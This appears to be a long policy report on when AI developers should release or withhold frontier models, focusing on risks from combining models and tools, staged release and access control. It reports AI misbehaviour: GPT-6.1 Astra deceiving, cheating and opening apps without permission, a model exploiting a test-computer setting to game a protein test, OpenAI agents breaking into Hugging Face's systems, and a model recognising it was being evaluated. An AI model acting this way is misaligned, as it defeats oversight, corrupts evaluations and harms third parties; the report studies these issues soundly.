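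The tests with biological models are close to what the Frontier Model Forum recommends, but they don't isolate the effect of combining Astra with those models. In the mutation test, Astra had access to three families of specialised models, and OpenAI doesn't report how it did without them. In a second test, Astra predicted how well variants of a virus shell would package genetic material. A simple method using a specialised protein model scored 0.288, while Astra, which had 5,000 labelled examples as well as output from that type of model, scored 0.528. This suggests a gain over the simple method, but the comparison doesn't include Astra without the specialised model's output.

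Tests that give a model tools can also go wrong in new ways. In a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, early versions of the model used the name of a setting on the test computer to work out how many answers were correct. A developer that saw only the scores might have mistaken this for biological skill.

The larger gap is in testing for misuse that combines models from different companies. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes people combining "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". But none of the misuse tests in the card's preparedness section pairs Astra with another developer's general-purpose model, a kind of test that Jones and colleagues ran on earlier models. The four tests for the High level in biology consist of questions about laboratory work and don't measure what a person could do by passing Astra's answers to a model with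 fewer safeguards.

Another gap is communication between agents that belong to the same user. OpenAI noticed this inside its coding software during internal testing, and it acknowledges that none of its measurements of unintended communication cover it. OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, since new interactions or different supporting software could bring out abilities that the tests missed. That caution is reasonable, but it comes without an estimate of how far a combination might exceed the bound.

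### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay, while other reports called it a cancellation.

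Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

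OpenAI's stated reasons concern an agent's behaviour with tools, including opening apps without permission. They involve combination only in the sense that the model needed tools to open apps. OpenAI did not cite misuse with another company's model, or skills that are safe individually but dangerous together. Because the fault lay in how the agent behaved, narrower permissions might have limited the damage but would not have made its reports honest.

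The case also shows that a capability threshold is only part of OpenAI's standard. The company released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because it judged the safeguards sufficient, then withheld a successor because of how that model behaved. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), supported withholding the successor but noted that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. Without the model's scores and the level required for release, outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard again.

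Baronchelli, not OpenAI, raised combination risk directly. Citing research on interacting agents, he said that testing each agent alone cannot always predict what a group will do, and that the group's size can change the outcome. His example was the coordinated activity of OpenAI agents against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That incident makes the concern credible, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved the same way.

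Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision but objected to a private company making it. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, also welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight. Barez said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not fix the underlying problem. A revised model should therefore be tested on tasks that its developers did not use to correct it, including tests with new combinations of tools.

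### Anthropic delays training and pauses releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models' abilities to projects in areas such as alignment.

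Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei presented the delay as a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher standard. He said no specific incident or concern had prompted it. The delay did not affect models customers were already using.

Amodei's essay also described a separate pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Johnson describes the six-week delay as a delay to a release, but Rojas and Ortutay both report that it applies to training.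 The distinction matters because Anthropic paused releases to improve its defences against misuse, but delayed training to improve security and alignment.

None of these reports gives combination risk as a reason for either decision, but some of the planned work could still reduce that risk. Better protection of the weights would make it harder for a thief to run a model without Anthropic's safeguards and combine it with anything else. Better classifiers would stop more harmful requests but might still miss a harmless-looking part of a harmful task that has been split up, as the filters tested by Brown and colleagues often did.

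Anthropic left the length of the training delay open, and Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. This is closer to a test of readiness than a fixed waiting period, although the reports don't include the company's criteria for satisfactory progress. For the standard to cover combinations of capabilities, Anthropic would need to include them in the tests it uses to decide when to resume training.

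### Official requirements

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers the risks of combinations most fully. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists access to tools, including other AI systems, and interactions with other models as possible sources of risk. Developers that sign must test a model with the kinds of tools and supporting software they expect users to give it, and must account for what misusers could realistically do. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria set in advance.

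The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators. But it largely leaves developers to choose which combinations to test. A company could test its agent thoroughly with its own tools and spend little time testing it with rival models.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, reached a second public draft in January 2025. It recommends that developers assess misuse risk, including marginal risk, before release. It also recommends considering how capable misusers might adapt a model or connect it to tools, and using outside experts in red-teaming. It treats companies that host or build on a model as sharing responsibility for managing misuse, which suits the risks of combining capabilities better than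 guidance addressed only to the original developer. But it doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could call for auditors to check whether a company tests its models with outside tools and other companies' systems. Otherwise, an auditor could approve a company's internal controls without examining any of the ways customers combine its models with those tools and systems.

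Ortutay reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for laws that could block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". Evaluators with this access can examine one company's unreleased models and safeguards in depth, but they would need similar access at a second company to test both companies' unreleased models together.

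Outside evaluation also takes time. Apollo Research, one of several outside organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra, had three days. It found little misbehaviour, but the model often recognised in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Three days would leave even less time to build and test combinations, so an audit requirement should specify the evaluators' time and access as well as their independence.

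## Releasing early or waiting: the arguments

Even after a developer has run every test it has time for and estimated the marginal risk, it may still not know what people will do with its model once they combine it with other things. It can release the model and learn from what happens, or hold it back while it looks for hazards and improves its safeguards. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-2 in 2019, and people still argue about whether it chose well.

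### The release of GPT-2 in stages

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it worried about malicious uses of the larger ones, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in the announcement, which AbuAssar quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Over the next nine months, the company published three larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text these versions generated.

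| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI used the time between releases to gather evidence. Four research organisations studied disinformation, extremist misuse, bias and ways to detect the model's text. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the largest one.

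The evidence was mixed. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought a working detector would need to recognise at least 99.9%. By November, however, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and judged that the last increase in size made the text only slightly more credible, so it published the full model.

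The delay had only a limited effect on what others did. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a full-size model. Outsiders had also built applications on the smaller versions, including a public website, a chatbot and a code-completion tool.

### What OpenAI and Miles Brundage took from it

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the company's caution with GPT-2 to a view it had since given up. This view held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, would arrive in a sudden leap, and that developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

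Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*, Brundage argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each stage, which is how iterative deployment works. He considered the caution necessary and responsible, and said security experts had appreciated it at the time. He did not object to learning from use, and is the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 article on the lessons of its early deployments.

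Brundage's account of the history is better. OpenAI widened access in steps, said in advance what might change its plan, and looked at the results before continuing. It is harder to tell whether the caution was excessive, because the absence of harm is weak evidence. If the chance of serious misuse had been 5%, there would have been none 19 times out of 20, whether or not the delay was sensible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, likewise says that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He adds that OpenAI tested the model while it could still turn it off. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI published the weights at every stage and could only withhold the next size.

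Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, compared the decision five years later to a trade in which someone foresees what the market will do but not when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. A company that warns too early about a real danger may find it harder to get people to listen when the danger arrives.

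### Real use reveals what tests miss

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can work out in advance, from theory and laboratory tests alone, every way a model will fail or people will misuse it.
2. Real use brings many of those ways to light.
3. Models improve in steps small enough that a developer can survive its mistakes with one model and apply the lessons to the next.

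If all three hold, releasing each model with suitable precautions makes later models safer. Early misuse of GPT-3 differed from what OpenAI had expected, which supports the first two.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and gave users more control. OpenAI regards the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the company learned all this without releasing the model to the public, so the case supports a long internal trial at least as well.

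An internal trial reveals much less about the risks of combining capabilities than a public release does. Staff mostly use their employer's tools and don't want to cause harm, so they won't reproduce what millions of outsiders try. Outsiders do try these things after a public release, but the developer sees only the part of this activity that passes through its own product.

Mowshowitz disputes the third premise. He thinks that several past models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, may have been sudden changes, and that a future model could be more dangerous and the old safeguards might not work on it. He still supports iterative deployment for now, but only if a company also uses it to work out when to stop.

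This objection is stronger when models are combined, because a pair of models can improve suddenly even when each developer makes steady progress. In Jones and colleagues' flawed-code experiment, Llama 2 70B rarely succeeded alone but did far better when paired with a newly released Claude model.

OpenAI accepts that some future model may pose unacceptable risks even given its benefits. It says it might then test the model in a controlled setting, limit access to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model itself. The remaining disagreement is whether a company used to small advances would recognise a large one in time.

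### Society needs time to adapt

OpenAI also argues that gradual releases help everyone else prepare, because people learn to deal with a technology by using it and cope better with several small changes than with one large one. If the capability is coming anyway, the public is better off encountering it early and in a weak form. For example, a bank that has seen a few clumsy AI-written frauds can retrain its staff before the convincing ones arrive.

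Releasing a model early gives attackers the same time to prepare as defenders. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who said the group began using AI years ago. Defenders gain from a release only if they adapt faster than attackers, which a large email provider may manage but a hospital with old software may not. Defenders' need for time to prepare is therefore a stronger argument for giving them early access than for releasing a model to everybody at once.

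A release can also shorten the time society has to adapt. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" for a huge increase in use of, interest in and spending on language models. Rivals can also learn from a released model by copying its behaviour or seeing what is possible. In its argument, OpenAI treats the speed of progress as fixed, although its own releases have helped to set it.

### Risk management matures through use

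*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares AI risk management with that of other industries. Nuclear regulators analyse a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators require trials that measure defined effects. AI has a broader and vaguer set of risks, and there is no record to study for incidents that have not happened yet. AI risk management could take decades to reach the same maturity. Karnofsky concludes that companies should adopt imperfect safety policies now and revise them often, because otherwise there would be hardly any risk management until the science settles.

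Karnofsky recommends the early release of safety policies, not of models. A company can correct a bad policy the following month, but the harm from a bad release may be permanent. His argument applies well to combination testing. The first tests of models with other companies' tools will be crude, but developers will improve them faster by running them than by waiting for a perfect method. They can run these tests on an unreleased model.

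The argument also depends on companies revising their policies, and Karnofsky found few public revisions by the end of 2024. He concedes that this approach is harder for governments, since each change to a law means another political fight. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### Withholding leaves the strongest models in few hands

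A developer that holds a model back from the public usually keeps using it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) fears that this will concentrate power inside the leading company. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a public release takes classifiers, legal work and extra training that slow research, and because a company racing towards much stronger AI gains less and less from serving today's customers.

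Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which estimated that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points on a capability index.

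Safety concerns could soon be the cause of the gap instead. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

Releasing a model only partly narrows the gap between its developer and the public. The public gets a version with safeguards and as much computing time as it can pay for, while the developer keeps the weights and can run thousands of copies without the same restrictions. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company could reduce secrecy without a release. It would do less about the gap in power, because evaluators who know what a model can do still can't use it for their own purposes.

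### Unfit for the public, unfit to build its successor

Patel's main argument concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Dario Amodei had proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days before any company could use it to build its successor.

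His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than letting the public use it. A faulty model could corrupt the successor's training data or leave hidden openings in its security.
2. The problems a developer must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with that work. If its monitors cannot catch a model helping someone to make a weapon, they cannot catch a group of agents sabotaging a data centre.
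3. A model that is unfit for the public is therefore unfit to build its successor.

Brinton published much the same argument eight days earlier. Patel would allow companies to build their safeguards between training a model and releasing it, and to have the public version refuse to do advanced AI research.

The second premise is the weak one, because it is plausible for monitoring and alignment but not for misuse. Suppose a model is honest, obeys its instructions and answers difficult chemistry questions well. Vetted staff could safely use it to write training code. But members of the public could pass its harmless answers to another model that has no safeguards, even if the first model's monitors worked correctly. Combination risk can therefore make a model less suitable for public release without affecting its suitability for work inside the company.

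A company could also satisfy Patel's rule by keeping a dangerous model from both the public and its own researchers. But the rule would give a company in a hurry a strong reason to release, since the waiting period would begin only at release. And because Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos internally once Fable was public, the public would be testing only Fable, the more restricted of the two.

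AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the essay very convincing but doubts that a public period without trouble would show that a model is safe for research. A public trial is a good way to find common faults, but simple arithmetic shows that it is a very poor way to rule out rare ones. If a model would cause one catastrophe every ten years on average, 90 days would pass without one about 98% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model was this dangerous would lower that estimate only to 4.9% after 90 days without a catastrophe.

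### Some harms cannot be undone

One argument for waiting is that a developer can learn by trial and error only if it notices its mistakes and can still repair the damage. It cannot reverse deaths or recall published weights, so it needs evidence about the risk of such irreversible harm before release.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, because slowing down only delays the fall. Mowshowitz thinks a company that keeps control of its model can release much more boldly than one that publishes the weights, since it has better options if something goes wrong.

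Delay can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If releasing a model would speed up medical research, some patients will not live through the wait. This argument is much weaker when the wait is short or when researchers can use the model in the meantime. Still, irreversibility alone cannot determine whether to release or wait, because either choice may cause irreversible losses.

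Writers disagree about how long a useful wait would have to be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

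### The public bears risks it did not accept

When a company sells access to a model, the company and its customer both expect to gain. If the customer uses the model to defraud a stranger, the stranger loses money because of a sale he had no part in. On this argument, people who carry a risk should have a say in it, so the company and its customers should not decide on the release by themselves. Fazl Barez's call for independent oversight after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view.

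OpenAI accepted part of the argument in 2022, when it wrote that a user's interests and society's may diverge. Its example was automated copywriting, which may help the people who publish the text while making public information worse. Combining products makes the problem harder to correct afterwards. A victim of fraud may be unable to find out that the criminal used three companies' products, and each company can blame the other two.

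Delaying a release also affects strangers without their consent, because they lose its benefits. A patient whose doctor would have used the model has no more say in a delay than someone defrauded with it had in the release, and a developer could not ask everyone's permission. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to let someone answerable to the public decide. It is not by itself a reason to wait, because that person might choose to release.

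### Rare severe misuse gives little warning

Developers who study how people use a released system learn mostly about frequent events. Spam appears in large amounts within days of a release, while an attack that kills many people may happen once, with no smaller attacks before it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They add that analysts cannot assign probabilities to the many possible catastrophes they have not thought of. They propose writing and refining detailed disaster scenarios, then having people estimate the likelihood and cost of each, as an insurer would.

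*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, 2026, uses a similar method, the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out which decisions led to it. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors examined which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a terrorist attack that used AI for cyber, biological or chemical harm. They sketched two hypothetical attacks and made nine falsifiable predictions about the first real one.

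In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper said the study defines a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage (Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). These thresholds come from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded model with private weights. If so, the most likely disasters depend on decisions that developers make before or at release, when waiting could still change them.

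The method suits combination risk because it starts from the harm and works back to everything an attacker would need, including components from different companies. But a scenario can be detailed and plausible without being likely. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable methods to sophisticated ones.

Juelich reports that on November 18, 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, announced that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the chatbots added to what a plotter could find elsewhere, or how many plotters could carry out such a plan.

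Defenders of early release can fairly object that if years without a catastrophe don't count as evidence of safety, no evidence could ever justify a release. The Belfer predictions partly answer this objection because they can turn out to be false. Before delaying a release, a developer could similarly write down which test results would end the delay.

### Competition weakens promised caution

A company that waits may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Most promises to wait are voluntary, so companies are likely to weaken them when keeping them becomes expensive. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Amodei wrote in September 2026 that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. This pressure can work even through a written policy, as with the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements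 when a rival releases a dangerous system.

Amodei answers that companies can also compete to be careful, which he calls a race to the top. When a new employee joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. The GPT-2 case gives some outside support, since Hugging Face and a group of researchers in Seattle adopted similar staged releases. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 show that companies sometimes wait even when waiting hurts them.

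These sacrifices may be small. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step, while Häggström says its inadequacy leaves him nearly speechless. Amodei's own proposal for the whole industry is a wait of 60 to 90 days. Apparently a company can wait much longer when its rivals have to wait too, which is a reason to prefer a common rule to separate promises.

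### The developer should carry the burden of proof

Amodei argues for such a rule in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if designed badly. Governments require the makers of these products to show that they are safe before selling them. Amodei believes frontier AI now belongs in the same group, and his main evidence is the effect of Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity.

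Amodei's proposal covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified outside body would have to test each one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the model posed unacceptable risks in these areas. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism in these decisions.

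Amodei had earlier asked only for transparency. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless work while missing the real dangers. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to control. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

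Combination risk is now the least clear part, and it weakens the comparison with aircraft. A regulator examines a complete aircraft, but an AI tester would examine one component, which customers would then join to tools and models the tester had never seen. A threshold based on computing power would also leave out most skills, tools and small scientific models. The proposal would work better if the tests had to include likely combinations and if major new components required another test.

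The wording of the rule decides who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. In one place, Amodei would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which requires the developer to show that its model is safe. In another, the government may block a model it determines is an unacceptable risk, which requires the government to show danger. Apollo Research judged its tests of GPT-6 Astra uninformative about the model's alignment. On that evidence, the first rule would hold the model back for more tests, while the second would allow its release.

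Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors. Large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than small companies can. The threshold on computing power reduces that concern, but it misses dangerous components that take little computing power to make.

### A calculation, as an illustration

A small model shows where these arguments conflict. All of its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a release contains a serious hazard, *q* the chance that waiting prevents the harm if the hazard exists, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *B* the benefit that people forgo during the wait. Waiting pays when

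*p* × *q* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *q* is 40% and *B* is 1. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × *L*, so waiting is better only if *L* is more than 50 times the benefit given up. Someone who expects a wave of spam will release the model, while someone who expects an epidemic will wait, and the two sides also dispute the other three numbers.

| Number | Why some would release | Why others would wait |
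|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious hazard (*p*) | Earlier fears, as with GPT-2, came to little | Tests have covered few combinations, and rare misuse gives no warning |
| Chance that waiting prevents the harm (*q*) | Many hazards appear only in use, and rivals may release anyway | Developers can improve their tests and safeguards, especially if rivals must wait too |
| Loss (*L*) | Most misuse is limited and people can repair the damage | A few cases could kill many people |
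| Benefit forgone (*B*) | Delay costs lives, defences and knowledge | Most of the benefit arrives later anyway |

The chance that waiting prevents the harm gets less attention than it deserves. If a hazard would be discovered only through public use, a private delay might have only a 5% chance of preventing the harm, and the loss would have to exceed 400 to justify waiting. Lifland might agree that waiting a few weeks achieves little. He reaches the opposite conclusion from OpenAI because he thinks the possible loss is enormous and that many years of work would achieve much more.

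The same hazard can justify delaying an open-weight model but not a hosted one, because an open-weight release is harder to reverse. Suppose the developer of a hosted model could notice the hazard and withdraw the model in time to avoid 80% of the loss. Waiting would then protect people only from the other 20%, so the total loss would have to exceed 250 to justify it. If the developer publishes the weights, it can avoid almost none of the loss by changing its mind, and the threshold goes back to about 50.

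A developer that waits also loses what it would have learned from people using the model. If those lessons are worth another 1, the threshold doubles from 50 to 100. Lessons should count only if the developer could not get them from a closed trial and acts on them. On Patel's argument, secrecy adds a further loss if the company keeps using the withheld model to build its successor. If that expected loss is 1, it also doubles the threshold.

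A single best guess for the loss can be badly misleading. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the loss would be 10 and a 1% chance that it would be 10,000. The most likely loss is far below 50, but the average is about 110, so waiting is better. The two sides can therefore agree about what will probably happen and still disagree about the release. An invented catastrophe with an invented probability can also dominate the result, so anyone who includes a catastrophe in the calculation should have to defend it.

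A developer can also use the model to decide how long to wait. Suppose *p* is still 5%, the loss would be 300 and each month of delay costs 1. If the first month of work has a 20% chance of preventing the harm, the second adds 10 percentage points and the third adds 5, the three months avoid expected losses of 3, 1.5 and 0.75. The third month avoids less than it costs, so the developer should wait two months and then release. These gains come from the work done in each month, so a company that delays release without doing that work gets none of them.

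A developer cannot test its model in combination with models that other companies have not yet released, so some of the risk from combining models will remain however long it waits. After release, the developer can reduce that risk only if it still controls access to its model.

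## Choosing who gets access and keeping the power to withdraw it

A developer that cannot test every combination before release can still limit how many people can try them, and can keep the ability to withdraw their access. It has several options between using a model only internally and letting anyone download it.

### Five levels of access

The table compares these options. Its last column refers to the four kinds of combination: a general model with another general model, a general model with a scientific one, an agent with tools or skills, and agents with other agents.

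| Access | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can take back | Combinations that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All activity on its own systems, if it keeps logs | Which staff use the model, and which tools and networks it can reach | The model itself | All four, but only staff can make them |
| Vetted users | Their identities, requests and answers | Who joins, and for what purpose | Any user's access | All four, among few people |
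| Public hosted service | Requests and answers, but often not who is behind them | Topics, accounts and volume of use | Access for one user or for everyone | By hand, one model with another (general or scientific); through an API, all four |
| Added features, such as tools and fine-tuning | Calls to tools it hosts, and the examples customers train on | Which features each customer gets | Each feature separately | All four, with less effort |
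| Downloadable weights | Little beyond download counts | Only what goes into the published version | Nothing that others have downloaded | All four, without any safeguard the user chooses to remove |

None of these options prevents people from copying text from one model to another. Developers can more easily control which tools a model uses. If a developer offers its model only through its own chat app, users get the tools it has chosen, but an API lets them connect the model to their own software. In a discussion of the blog post *Staged release*, one reader objects that users normally decide what software to build around a model. Another replies that a developer can prevent some of this by offering only its own interface, or an API with rate limits and monitoring. Even a chat app is an incomplete barrier, since agents can now operate a web browser and type into the chat window.

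Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a customer's own examples, deserves a separate decision because it changes the model that the developer tested. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the customer doesn't intend this. On a hosted service, the altered model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still monitor it and shut it down.

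Vetting makes it harder for a user to split a task across several accounts, because the developer knows who owns each one. It doesn't show the developer what a user does with an answer elsewhere. Internal use is the easiest to observe, but developers still have to monitor it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems until a week later.

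### How a staged release should work

In a staged release, a developer widens access or adds features in steps, with checks between them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. For hosted models, *Staged release* describes starting with a weaker version, a few users, or fewer features. It tentatively recommends launching a frontier model without fine-tuning or powerful supporting software. Alternatively, the developer could give more access only to trusted users, or to few enough untrusted users that it can watch them closely.

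According to the post, staging probably doesn't matter much when a new model is only slightly better than existing ones, or when a developer already tests, protects and monitors its models well. The post adds that no company seems to do all of that well yet. The argument about slightly better models is weaker for combination risk, because a pair of models used together can improve suddenly.

A developer should write down in advance what it will test at each stage and what result will allow it to continue. For combination risk, the plan could look like this:

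| Stage | What to test | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model with the tools that staff connect to it, and with the strongest open-weight partner | No unexplained breach of permissions, and added risk below a set limit |
| Vetted users | The model with users' own tools, and how often safeguards block honest work | An acceptable rate of false alarms, and a fix for every serious fault |
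| Capped public access | Monitoring of strangers' accounts, including split tasks attempted by paid testers | Monitors catch a set share of those attempts before they succeed |
| General access | Each new tool or fine-tuning option, one at a time | Earlier results still hold with the feature switched on |
| Before publishing weights, if at all | Copies without safeguards, joined to the best other components | The risk is acceptable even if nobody can correct it later |

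A first stage without incidents is poor evidence about misuse after a wider release. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try a particular harmful combination. Among 1,000 users chosen at random, there is about a 1% chance that anyone would try it, while among 10 million users about 100 would. Vetting lowers the chance in the first stage further because it selects people who have a reputation to lose, no wish to cause harm, and little reason to pass the model's answers to another model that lacks safeguards.

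The developer has to pay testers to act as attackers and give them the other models and tools an attacker would have. Trusted users are more helpful for finding legitimate work that the safeguards block and accidents during ordinary use.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. On April 7, Anthropic gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software, but not to the public. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted access because the model was good enough at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

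By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was also adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The first stage showed that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and repairing the software. These findings concern the model's benefits. The update doesn't describe any attempted misuse by a partner, but partners selected for their trustworthiness were unlikely to attempt any.

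Anthropic wrote on June 2 that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

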